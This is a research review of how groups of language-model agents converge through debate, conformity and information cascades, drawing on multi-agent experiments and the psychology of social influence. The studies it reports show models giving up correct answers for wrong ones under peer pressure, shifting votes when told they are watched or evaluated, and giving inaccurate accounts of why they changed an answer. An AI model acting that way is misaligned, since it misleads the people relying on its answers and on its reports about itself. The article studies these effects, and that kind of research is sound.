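# Conformity, Groupthink and Opinion Convergence among Interacting Language-Model Agents

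## How groups of language-model agents are made to discuss and decide

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, having learned from a very large body of human writing which pieces tend to follow which. Since about 2023, researchers and software developers have had several models, or several copies of one model, work on the same problem and read one another's replies. Each running copy is an *agent*, and the other agents whose replies it reads are its *peers*. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) lists machine translation, question answering from retrieved documents and grading other models' work among the uses of such groups.

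Agents that read one another's replies usually end up agreeing. Whether their agreement is a good reason for confidence depends on the procedure that produced it. In the usual procedure, called *multi-agent debate*, the agents answer, read one another's answers, answer again and vote. Despite the name, the standard version does not assign them opposing sides.

### One experiment from start to finish

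Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, to five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In round 0 every copy received the same prompt and answered without seeing the others' responses. All five chose the same option on 3,852 questions, which were not used further. The other 1,048, apart from eight with missing records, went on to round 1. In each of three separate conditions, every copy started from its own round-0 answer and answered again. It saw nothing from its peers in the control condition, only their answers in the second, and both their answers and their reasoning in the third.

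Suppose that on one of these questions three agents have chosen B and two have chosen F. Agents don't count themselves among their peers, so each F agent sees three Bs and one F, while each B agent sees two of each. If one F agent then switches to B, the split becomes four to one. Hao and colleagues stop after one such round and take the majority answer, which here would be B. He and colleagues run two rounds, and in the second the last F agent would see four Bs and might well switch too.

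The group is then unanimous, but its official answer is still B, as it would have been in a vote at round 0. The outcome would have changed only if a B agent had switched to F.

The general recipe is short enough to write down. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) uses three operations, which look like this if the solitary first answer counts as round 0:

$$x_i^{0} = S_i(q), \qquad x_i^{t+1} = U_i\big(q,\; x_i^{t},\; X_{-i}^{t}\big), \qquad \hat{y} = A\big(X^{T}\big)$$

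Here $q$ is the question, $x_i^t$ is what agent $i$ wrote in round $t$, and $X_{-i}^t$ is what the other agents wrote in that round. $S_i$ produces the first answer and $U_i$ the revised one. After the last round, $T$, the rule $A$ turns all the final replies $X^T$ into one group answer $\hat{y}$. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) studies the simplest case, in which all agents share the same model and parameters, every agent sees every answer from the previous round, and $A$ picks the most frequent final answer. Without $U_i$, the procedure is *independent voting*, the obvious alternative to debate, which takes much less computation.

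Hao and colleagues point out that "independent" in their design means only that the agents did not communicate. It does not mean that the answers were statistically independent, which would make five matching answers count as five separate pieces of evidence. Copies of one model share the same knowledge and errors, so although the agents did not influence one another on the 3,852 unanimous questions, their agreement is much weaker evidence than five separate confirmations would be.

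### The choices that change results

Papers on "debate" can differ in nearly every part of this setup. Zargari Marandi (2026) objects in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* that researchers typically hold the procedure fixed while varying the models, which makes it hard to tell what the procedure contributes.

Some peers are *live* models that answer for themselves, as in the experiment above. Others are *scripted*: the experimenter writes their answers into the prompt, so no second model is needed. Live peers show how a real group behaves, but the experimenter cannot choose their answers, which depend on how hard the question is. Hao and colleagues counted 1,811 cases in which an agent had started out wrong and kept its answer when asked again alone. No peer had the right answer in 891 of these cases, and most peers had it in only 205. Live groups therefore offer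 few chances to study how such agents respond to a correct majority. In a further test, the same researchers constructed the peers' answers so that exactly none, one, two or three of the four peers were right.

Scripting the peers gives researchers fine control over what the peers claim and how many of them claim it. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models saw the supposed answers of five or ten other participants. Going from five to ten often made little difference, but the answer itself mattered a lot. Models moved readily towards an answer close to their own output and hardly at all towards one remote from it. Because scripted peers never react, such a test measures one agent's response to a fixed crowd and cannot show the members of a group converging.

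Agents may see only their peers' answers, or the answers with reasons. Answers alone let an agent count how many peers hold each view. Reasons also let it check the peers' arguments, but they can mislead it. Sharing reasons uses more tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). In the GPT-4o experiment, the round with reasons brought the total to 7,019 tokens per question, compared with 4,522 with answers alone.

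Agents can all reply at once to the previous round, or they can speak in turn, so that later speakers have heard more of the current round. In a small study of one kind of task, Zargari Marandi compared such schedules on 20 macroeconomic events with matched prompts, running each five times. Agents that saw the current round's contributions referred to their peers more, and agents that never saw one another's contributions produced the most varied arguments. Agents agreed faster when an outside judge model reordered the speakers and silenced one in each round than when everyone simply read the whole previous round. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) uses a mixed design in which the agents argue in turn over one piece of a logic puzzle, and then each decides whether to revise its own answer on that piece before the group moves to the next.

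Agents usually see the whole discussion, but experimenters can restrict this. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate on legal questions, limits each agent to the two most recent turns. Other studies place agents in a network where each one reads only its neighbours' messages, which matters a great deal when the agents are discussing opinions rather than exam questions.

The agents in a group can be plain copies of one model, copies instructed to play different roles, or different models. He and colleagues use three models from different vendors and give each a separate persona, in the hope that their blind spots overlap less. Roles by themselves may do little for accuracy. In *Exploring Collaboration Mechanisms for LLM Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) instructed copies of GPT-3.5 to be either "easy-going" or "overconfident" and formed groups of three in all four possible mixtures. After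 three rounds of debate, the groups scored between 66.0 and 70.4 per cent on 50 high-school exam questions, with no clear difference among them. In further tests with two to ten agents, the mixture visibly affected how often groups reached a consensus, and groups made up entirely of easy-going agents were more likely to reach one. The model is old and the question set small, but changing a few words of instruction changed how much the agents agreed without clearly changing how often they were right, which is reason enough not to use agreement as a measure of accuracy.

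The last design choice is how the discussion ends. *L-MAD* separates voting rules, under which agents talk for a fixed number of rounds (three, say) and then vote, from consensus rules, under which agents signal agreement or disagreement at each turn and continue until enough of them agree. The final agreement under a consensus rule is therefore partly a product of the stopping condition. Voting has its own problems, such as ties, which *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* resolves with a designated supervisor model.

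### The original hope

Most of this work builds on *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du and colleagues, 2023). The basic set-up was three copies of GPT-3.5 debating over two rounds, and the paper also tested a mixed pair of ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The hope was that a model that had made an arithmetic error or invented a fact would compare its answer with those of agents that had not, and correct it. Du and colleagues reported better reasoning and factual accuracy than a single model achieved, but researchers have since disputed how much of that gain comes from the discussion and how much from simply having several answers to count.

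Du and colleagues also noticed that their agents were rather "agreeable" and that a group could settle on a wrong answer. Mutual correction works only if agents give way when their peers are right and hold firm when their peers are wrong. Agents that always give way will still reach agreement. Zhang and colleagues, working with the same generation of models, described the behavior they saw as human-like conformity. With that term, the field adopted a distinction from social psychology that it has not always handled carefully.

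### Following others for what they know, or to fit in

In the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic experiment, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), groups of seven to nine students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one of them had instructions to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. People judging alone erred less than 1 per cent of the time, but the 123 students who faced the false majority went along with it in 36.8 per cent of those judgments, though about a quarter of them never did. It is just as fair to emphasise the participants' independence. *The Psychologist*, reporting on a review of 20 textbooks, noted that 95 per cent of participants defied the majority at least once, a figure that none of the books gave.

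The students Asch interviewed gave quite different reasons for yielding. Some had concluded, "I am wrong, they are right," while others went along "not to spoil your results".

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, introduced the names still used for this difference. *Informational* influence leads a person to accept what others say as evidence about reality, while *normative* influence leads a person to conform to what others expect. The two usually occur together, so Deutsch and Gerard varied Asch's set-up to separate them. Students in booths pressed buttons and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. Under these more anonymous conditions they still made an average of 5.92 errors in the majority's direction over two series of 18 judgments. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the remaining influence largely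 to information, and compared it with learning that a trusted measuring instrument disagrees with one's eyes. Other students in the same booths were told that they were a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. They averaged 12.47 errors, even though the prize was for accuracy, and seven of the 15 mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the group.

The concept of informational influence applies fairly easily to language models. A peer's answer is text in the prompt that bears on what the right answer is, and models ordinarily use such text. "Fitting in" is harder to apply because Deutsch and Gerard defined expectations through feelings. Meeting expectations brings solidarity and approval, and failing to meet them brings alienation. Whether language models have anything like these feelings is an open question, but conformity experiments do not need to settle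 it as long as researchers state what they measured.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a question with no correct answer, whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt told the model which fruit it privately preferred, and scripted peers preferred the other. One sentence in the prompt said either that ballots carried names or that they were secret. A model showed normative conformity if it sided with its peers more often when ballots carried names. With four peers, four of the six models did so. GPT-5.1 did not, but its choices shifted strongly when the prompt added that the vote would affect a later evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest open model tested, barely responded to any of these changes.

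Sentences about being watched and judged change the votes of most of these models. Several explanations fit. Models learn from human writing, in which people adjust their opinions when their names are attached, and they are also trained to do what a prompt seems to ask for, so a remark about evaluation may work as a hint about the wanted reply. The experimenters typed in the "private preference", so it was not an opinion the model had formed. Bito and colleagues compared the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B and suggest that the two kinds of conformity have distinct mechanisms inside the model. They may be right, but any two different sentences in a prompt would probably produce different activations.

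Papers also use the labels differently. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* calls a condition "normative" when peers choose words that the model itself does not favour. Hao and colleagues compare the old distinction between normative and informational influence to their own, between bare answers and answers with reasons. But a bare answer from four peers is already evidence, as it was for the students in the booths, so an agent that adopts it is not necessarily trying to fit in. Asch (1956) raised the underlying problem in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, where he called the notion of conformity "a restatement, in the guise of an explanation" of the events it was supposed to explain.

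All five agents ended on B, but their agreement alone doesn't show how they reached that answer or whether it is correct. The two that began with F may have read the others' reasoning and found a mistake in their own, gone along with the majority, or changed their answer because they were asked a second time. The three that began with B may have chosen it because of a gap in training that they shared.

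## What a changed answer shows: instability, conformity and persuasion

An agent that answers F in round 0 and B in round 1 has *flipped*, whatever the reason. The *flip rate* is the share of answers that change. For a second round held under some condition $c$, it is

$$F_c = \frac{\#\{i : a_i^{c} \neq a_i^{0}\}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of agent-question pairs (one agent answering one question), $a_i^{0}$ is the round-0 answer in pair $i$, and $a_i^{c}$ is the later answer.

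A high flip rate in a debate does not by itself show that the agents follow one another, because models also change their answers with no peer present. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each of 198 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, three times in identical words, and its three answers to 62 of them were not all the same. When they showed the model an earlier answer of its own and told it to "answer this question again", 8.8 per cent of the answers changed. When they asked it to "reconsider" the question instead, 16.7 per cent changed. The flip rate also does not distinguish corrected mistakes from new ones.

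Some earlier work looked for the causes of changed answers by comparing agents' answers before and after a discussion. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney did this with private answers in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, and found that the agents were susceptible to peer pressure and had difficulty keeping up their assigned cultural personas. This comparison does not show what the agents would have answered the second time without the discussion.

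### Three second answers from one first answer

The GPT-4o experiment addresses that gap with a control condition in which each agent answers again alone. Its five agents and 1,040 contested questions give 5,200 agent-question pairs. In all three conditions, the prompt included the agent's round-0 answer, without the reasoning behind it, and ended with the same request to reconsider. None of the prompts mentioned a majority or included information about the peers' reliability.

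Let $a_i^{sr}$ be the answer in the control condition (*sr* for self-reflection), $a_i^{so}$ the answer after seeing only the peers' stances, and $a_i^{r}$ the answer after seeing their reasoning as well. $P_i$ is the set of answers that the four peers gave in round 0. Hao and colleagues then sort the changes as follows:

- *Reconsideration instability*: $a_i^{sr} \neq a_i^{0}$. The agent changes when asked again alone.
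- *Strict conformity*: $a_i^{sr} = a_i^{0}$, but $a_i^{so} \neq a_i^{0}$ and $a_i^{so} \in P_i$. The agent keeps its answer alone and takes over a peer's answer once it sees the peers' answers.
- *Reasoning-only adoption*, or persuasion: $a_i^{sr} = a_i^{so} = a_i^{0}$, but $a_i^{r} \neq a_i^{0}$ and $a_i^{r} \in P_i$. The agent moves to a peer's answer only when it also sees reasons.

No pair can fall into two of these classes. The full account for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro is this:

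| What the agent did | Pairs | Share of 5,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when asked again alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Stable alone, adopted a peer's answer on seeing answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Stable until it saw reasons, then adopted a peer's answer | 487 | 9.4% |
| Kept its answer in all three conditions | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Stable alone, later moved to an answer no peer had given | 143 | 2.8% |

The *strict conformity rate* excludes the 1,923 unstable pairs from the denominator, because when an agent changes its answer anyway, the change cannot be attributed to its peers. That leaves 5,200 − 1,923 = 3,277 pairs, so the rate is 960 / 3,277 = 29.3 per cent.

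This number is hard to work out from just the flip rates, which were 37.0 per cent when agents were asked again alone, 46.9 per cent when they saw their peers' answers and 50.6 per cent when they also saw the reasons. Counting every flip in the answers-only condition as conformity gives 47 per cent, which is far too high. Subtracting the solitary rate gives about 10 per cent, which is too low, because seeing peers also steadies some agents. Of the 1,923 agents that changed their answer alone, 581 kept it when they saw their peers' answers. For Qwen3-Plus, a model from Alibaba, subtraction gives an impossible negative rate, because the model changed 74.1 per cent of its answers when asked again alone and only 47.8 per cent when it saw its peers' answers.

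### Right to wrong, and wrong to right

Adoption is *harmful* when an agent moves from a right answer to a wrong one and *beneficial* when it moves from a wrong answer to the right one. The 960 cases of strict conformity consisted of 295 harmful, 349 beneficial and 316 wrong-to-wrong moves. Beneficial moves made up 54.2 per cent of the changes that affected accuracy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 50.5 to 57.9.

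Summaries of this paper often report the opposite. Its June 2026 version described conformity as predominantly harmful, with 63.6 per cent of cases going from correct to wrong. Adding 295 and 316 from the later counts gives 611, which is 63.6 per cent of 960, so the June version evidently counted wrong-to-wrong moves as harmful. Adding the same two categories for each model reproduces the June version's range of 57 to 77 per cent for the harmful share. A move between two wrong answers does not reduce accuracy, although it can enlarge a bloc behind one wrong answer before a vote.

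Raw counts also don't account for how many agents had the chance to switch. Only contested questions entered round 1, so all 1,466 agents that started out right and stable had at least one wrong peer to follow. Of the 1,811 that started out wrong and stable, only 920 had a correct peer whose answer they could adopt, and 349 of those (38 per cent) adopted it. Of the agents that started out right and stable, 295 (20 per cent) switched to a wrong answer.

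That comparison is still not like for like, because agents with the right answer tended to have more company. More than half of them (768) had three peers on their side, compared with 270 of the 920 wrong agents. Hao and colleagues therefore compare agents with the same number $k$ of peers sharing their own answer, and average the rates with common weights:

$$\bar H = \sum_{k=0}^{3} w_k H_k, \qquad \bar B = \sum_{k=0}^{3} w_k B_k$$

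$H_k$ is the rate of harmful adoption among agents with $k$ supporters, $B_k$ is the rate of beneficial adoption, and $w_k$ is the share of all 2,386 pairs that had $k$ supporters.

| Peers sharing the agent's own answer | Weight | Harmful, answers only | Beneficial, answers only | Harmful, with reasons | Beneficial, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6% | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
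| 1 | 19.2% | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 25.8% | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 43.5% | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |
| Weighted average (approximate) | | 24% | 33% | 32% | 40% |

On average, then, GPT-4o switched from wrong answers to right ones more readily than from right to wrong. The top row shows the reverse, with 94 of the 98 agents that alone held the right answer abandoning it for a wrong one after reading their peers' reasoning. Part of the gap in that row arises because every peer of a lone correct agent is wrong, while an agent alone in giving a particular wrong answer may have only one correct peer.

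The direction of change thus depends heavily on the peers' answers. The test with constructed peers isolates this effect, using 250 agents that had started out wrong and stayed wrong when asked alone. With no correct peer among the four, 5.6 per cent of the agents gave the right answer in the next round. The share was 14.0 per cent with one correct peer, 61.2 per cent with two and 89.2 per cent with three. Between none and one, only the fourth peer changed while the other three kept backing the same wrong answer, so one correct peer against three raised the share by about eight percentage points. Adding the second and third correct peers also changed the majority.

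On the contested questions, individual accuracy rose from 36.9 per cent in round 0 to 42.2 per cent when agents reconsidered alone and 45.9 per cent when they read their peers' reasoning. But a majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35 per cent of the time in both cases, and the round with peers' reasoning used 57 per cent more tokens. A vote changes only when a different option takes the lead, and the questions that the group got right because of peers' reasoning were offset by those it got wrong because of it. This result may not hold for debate in general.

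The proportions differ in other models. Five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions and changed 11.9 per cent of their answers to those when asked alone, so conformity (136 cases) was more common than instability (84). Qwen3-Plus, which had a very high solitary flip rate, had 169 cases of conformity and about 1,250 of instability. Strict conformity occurred in about 22 per cent of stable pairs for DeepSeek and 39 per cent for Qwen. Harmful and beneficial adoptions were almost equal in number, at 39 and 40 for DeepSeek and 37 and 39 for Qwen, and these samples are too small to show which is more frequent. The conformity rate seems less sensitive to the experimental settings than the flip rate. When Hao and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, from 0 to 1 on GPQA-Diamond, solitary flips rose from 39 to 47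 per cent while strict conformity stayed between 26 and 29 per cent.

### When the peers give reasons

A change counts as persuasion if the agent kept its answer when shown only its peers' answers but changed it when shown their reasoning too, whether or not that reasoning was good. Of the 487 cases, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong and 175 from one wrong answer to another. Reasoning did not reliably move these agents towards the truth, though they are an unusual group because they had already withstood their peers' answers alone.

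To see what in the reasoning had changed the agents' answers, Hao and colleagues ran a one-peer test on 500 cases, chosen because similar ones had gone wrong before. The prompt presented a correct answer as the agent's own earlier one, and a scripted peer gave a fixed wrong one. The peer's message was a bare answer, an assertion that the answer was correct, a paragraph of generic text that didn't address the problem ("fits the overall context of the question"), or a plausible but false argument about the specific question.

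| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text without content | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| False argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The figures are the shares that adopted the wrong answer. GPT-4o was 13.4 points more likely to adopt it after empty text in the shape of an argument than after a plain assertion. DeepSeek was 12.0 points less likely, and the difference was small for Qwen. All three were most likely to adopt the wrong answer when the false argument dealt with the question. The absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary debate, since the researchers picked vulnerable cases and the assigned earlier answer was the agent's real one in only 253 of the 500. The messages also differed in length. Still, the June version's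 conclusion that the form of reasoning alone persuades models does not extend from GPT-4o to the other two.

### BenchForm and the missing control

Most studies of conformity do not have the model answer a second time alone for comparison. In an influential example, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, under five protocols. In the *Raw* protocol, the model answers alone. In the other four, it answers after six scripted agents, who all give the right answer under *Correct Guidance* and the same wrong answer under *Wrong Guidance*. *Trust* and *Doubt* add a history of earlier questions. Under Trust, the agents answered all the earlier questions correctly but get the current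 one wrong. Doubt reverses this pattern.

Let $Q^P_{\checkmark}$ and $Q^P_{\times}$ be the questions a model gets right and wrong under protocol $P$, with $R$ for Raw, $T$ for Trust and $D$ for Doubt. For the three protocols meant to mislead, the *conformity rate* is the share of questions answered correctly alone that the model then gets wrong. The *independence rate* is the share it still gets right under both Trust and Doubt:

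$$CR^{P} = \frac{|Q^{P}_{\times} \cap Q^{R}_{\checkmark}|}{|Q^{R}_{\checkmark}|}, \qquad IR = \frac{|Q^{T}_{\checkmark} \cap Q^{D}_{\checkmark} \cap Q^{R}_{\checkmark}|}{|Q^{R}_{\checkmark}|}$$

Under Correct Guidance the conformity rate runs in the opposite direction, as the share of initially wrong answers that become right.

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
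| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Larger models in a family were usually more independent. The independence rate rose from 19.6 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 to 57.6 per cent for the 72-billion version. The 7-billion version almost always adopted its peers' answer, whether right or wrong. When the six agents were wrong, it gave a wrong answer to 95.3 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and when they were right, it corrected 98.7 per cent of its errors.

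$CR^P$ counts a change to any wrong answer, whether or not a peer gave it. Under Doubt, the peers give the right answer, so a model that switches to a wrong one has moved away from them. The highest rates in the table therefore measure distrust of a group with a bad record, which is close to the opposite of conformity as Hao and colleagues define it.

The other feature is that the measures depend on a single Raw answer to each question. GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed if Weng and colleagues had simply asked the same question again, and $CR^P$ includes all of those that went from right to wrong. They ran the whole benchmark three times and most rates varied little, but this shows only that the average is steady, since the same amount of instability can recur in each run. Instability also lowers the independence rate, which requires several correct answers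 in a row. A model that gets a given question right nine times out of ten, whatever its peers say, would get it right under both Trust and Doubt only 81 per cent of the time.

Comparisons between protocols are better evidence than the rates themselves. When its peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, Llama3-70B went wrong on 14.7 per cent of the questions under Wrong Guidance and 44.4 per cent under Trust. Instability common to both protocols cannot account for a 30-point difference, so the peers' good record under Trust probably explains it, unless the longer prompt makes the model less stable. Weng and colleagues call their setup a "necessary, yet not sufficient" test for conformity, which seems right.

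They also asked two of the models to explain their choices in cases counted as conformity. Llama3-70B said it had been influenced in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260, although Qwen2-72B had answered wrongly twice as often under Wrong Guidance. A model's own account of why it changed its answer therefore can't replace a control.

### How much a control can explain

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, include the kind of control that BenchForm lacks. They tested six small open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of questions, with no randomness in the models' word choice, and measured the share of initially right answers that became wrong. That share was 10.3 per cent after a plain request to double-check, 19.7 per cent after six lines of neutral reminders, and 57.4 per cent after six lines asserting a wrong answer, each credited to a numbered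 "Person". Instability therefore accounts for a sizeable part of the change in these models, but well under half of it.

Hu and Qu then removed the persons and kept only the sentence "The answer is X", written six times. The rate was 66.5 per cent, higher than with the persons. Crediting the lines to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4 per cent, and naming an option that did not exist lowered it to 15.2 per cent. These models were moved mostly by a repeated claim that some available option was correct. The models are small, and in the main test the wrong answer was the one each model ranked highest among the wrong options, which makes it easy to adopt. With a wrong option picked at random, however, the rate was still 60.7 per cent. The finding also matters for the stricter design of Hao and colleagues, because their control removes the peers and the peers' answers together. It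 shows that the added text changed the agent's answer, but it cannot show that it mattered whose answers they were.

The option a model switches to also helps distinguish conformity from instability. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, showed 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters the answers of scripted peers, who unanimously backed a wrong option chosen without regard to its plausibility. On MMLU, an easier, four-option predecessor of MMLU-Pro, the models switched 22.8 per cent of their right answers to the peers' option. Of all the right answers they abandoned, 83.6 per cent went to that option. If unprompted changes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, only about a third would go to the peers' option. On that assumption, instability could account for about a quarter of the abandoned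 answers, and the rest followed the peers.

They measure both *Resistance*, the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and *Receptivity*, the share of wrong answers that it gives up for correct peers' answers. Weng and colleagues had proposed reducing conformity with a *Reflection* prompt, which asks the model to double-check its answer. On MMLU, Reflection raised Resistance by 7.9 points but lowered Receptivity by 15.3. The four other prompts that demanded an immediate answer also raised one measure and lowered the other. Letting models reason step by step raised Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6, but only on MMLU subjects where the models could work out the answers for themselves. A falling conformity rate can therefore mean that a model has become better at telling right peers from wrong ones, or only that it adopts its peers' answers less often,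 whether they are right or wrong.

The GPT-4o experiment had the same problem. A statistical model using round-0 features, such as the size of the opposing bloc, predicted fairly well which agents would adopt a peer's answer (0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it predicted harmful adoption much less well (0.66). Hao and colleagues then told the fifth of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer not to change their own just because others differed. Harmful adoption fell by 1.4 points and beneficial adoption by 2.1 in that group, and accuracy did not measurably change.

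### An answer the agent would have reached alone

Suppose that one of the agents that began with F switches to B after seeing its peers' answers, but also switches to B when asked again alone. It has adopted a peer's answer, but it makes the same switch without seeing its peers. The strict definition classifies this as instability, not conformity, which seems right for this agent.

Such cases are common. In the answers-only condition, 2,141 of the 5,200 pairs ended on a peer's answer that the agent had not held before. Of these, 960 meet the strict definition, and in the other 1,181 (55 per cent) the agent had also changed its answer when alone. This is to be expected when the peers are copies of the same model, because they give the answers the model is inclined to give, and an agent that changes its answer for no particular reason will often land on one of them. Landing on a peer's answer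 is therefore much weaker evidence of influence here than in Hussain and Nielbo's test, where the model had no particular inclination towards the peers' answer.

The strict definition, however, excludes too much. It depends on whether the agent changed its answer when alone, not on which answer it changed to. An agent that switches from F to C alone but from F to B among its peers was influenced by them, yet it counts as unstable. Each agent also had only one solitary retrial. An agent that would keep its answer in nine retrials out of ten may have changed it in that one and been excluded, while an agent that wavers may have kept its answer alone and then changed it by chance when it could see its peers. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the single retrial can miss adoption. These errors can raise or lower the figure, so 29.3 per cent is an estimate, not a lower or upper bound.

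A better question for such agents is how much the peers changed the *probability* of an answer. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* does this for six models of 2026. Each model chose a word for a blank in a sentence 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that $n$ other participants had all chosen a particular word, always the one of a pair that the model itself chose less often. If $\hat s_0$ and $\hat s_n$ are the shares of trials in which it picked that word, the *conformity shift* is

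$$\Delta_n = \hat s_n - \hat s_0$$

For example, if a model picks the word in 30 of 100 trials alone and in 70 of 100 with peers, the shift is 40 percentage points. At least 40 of the 70 choices depended on the peers. Up to 30 would have occurred anyway, but no one can tell which ones. We can therefore measure the peers' effect on the model's choices overall, but cannot tell whether they caused a particular reply.

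The shifts were largest in the hard case, when the participants backed a word that the model sometimes wrote unprompted. There the average shift was 22 points with one participant and 49 with ten. With ten, it ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For words the model had never written, the average shift was 30 points if the meaning was close to the model's favourite and zero if it was remote. The test covers only ten sentences and a narrow kind of task. Each trial was also a fresh conversation in which the model had no earlier answer to give up, so the shifts are not flip rates and cannot be compared with the 29.3 per cent. They do show that current frontier models can still be influenced in this way, mainly towards answers they were already somewhat inclined to give.

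## Wrong majorities and correct minorities

When an agent adopts a peer's answer, it also changes what the other agents read next. In the group of three Bs and two Fs, if one F agent switches to B, the other then faces four Bs. A *majority cascade* is a series of such switches, in which each one enlarges the majority that leads the next agent to switch.

A single agent can conform, even to a scripted crowd. A cascade requires live agents and at least two adoptions, one of which helped cause the other. If both F agents had switched in round 1 in response to the same three Bs, the group would have reached agreement through two separate acts of conformity, without a cascade.

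It is hard to prove that one agent adopted a position because an earlier agent held it. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, proposes a simple test for agents that judge an application in turn. A cascade has occurred if the earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence does. The paper reports that small models agreed about 90 per cent of the time and corrected 20 per cent of errors, while models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected almost none. It attributes the larger models' results to later agents passing on the first agent's decision unchanged. But copies of a capable model may agree that often without any contact, in which case one agent's position would still predict the next one's. Five copies of GPT-4o agreed on most questions before they saw one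 another's replies. The two explanations can be separated only by having each later agent also judge the application alone.

How far a cascade spreads also depends on more than the agents' readiness to conform. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents on a simulated social network decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. The reach of a post depended on both the post and the network. Measurements of a single agent predicted the cascades only when they included the agent's number of contacts as well as the fraction who had shared the post. The simulations don't show whether cascades mislead a group, because there is no right answer about whether to share a post.

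### How a sensible crowd goes wrong

Two economics papers from 1992 showed that people can follow others to the wrong choice without any weakness of character or wish to fit in. One of them, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, equal in quality to everyone else's, and sees where earlier arrivals went but not their hints.

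Suppose that 99 hints favour B, but the person with the only hint for A arrives first and goes there. The second person's hint for B cancels the first person's hint for A, so she follows the prior odds, which favour A, and goes there too. She would have gone to A whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as the second. All 100 eat at A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

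If the second person had followed her own hint, the third would have known about it and chosen B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls the harm that her sensible choice does to the others a "herd externality". He adds that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Likewise, in round 0 of a debate, no agent sees another agent's answer.

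*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) says that an *informational cascade* occurs when a person's action no longer depends on their own information. In the paper's simplest model, people decide in turn whether to adopt or reject something, and the two choices are equally likely to be right. Each person has a private signal that is correct with probability $p$. The first person follows their signal. The second follows theirs if it agrees with the first person's choice and otherwise tosses a coin.

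Take $p = 0.7$ and a third person who has seen two people adopt but whose own signal favours rejecting. That signal cancels out the first person's choice, which leaves the second person's. The second person would have adopted with probability 0.85 if adopting is right and 0.65 if it is wrong, so adopting is right with probability 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.65), or about 0.57. The third person therefore adopts. From here on nobody's choice reveals anything about their signal, and the tenth or the hundredth person reasons exactly as the third did. In a long queue, the probability that everyone settles on the right choice is

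$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

For $p = 0.7$ this is about 0.75, so about one such queue in four settles on the wrong choice. A single person is right 70 per cent of the time, so even an endless queue is only about five percentage points more accurate. A secret majority vote among three people with independent signals would be right 78 per cent of the time, and one among eleven people would be right 92 per cent of the time.

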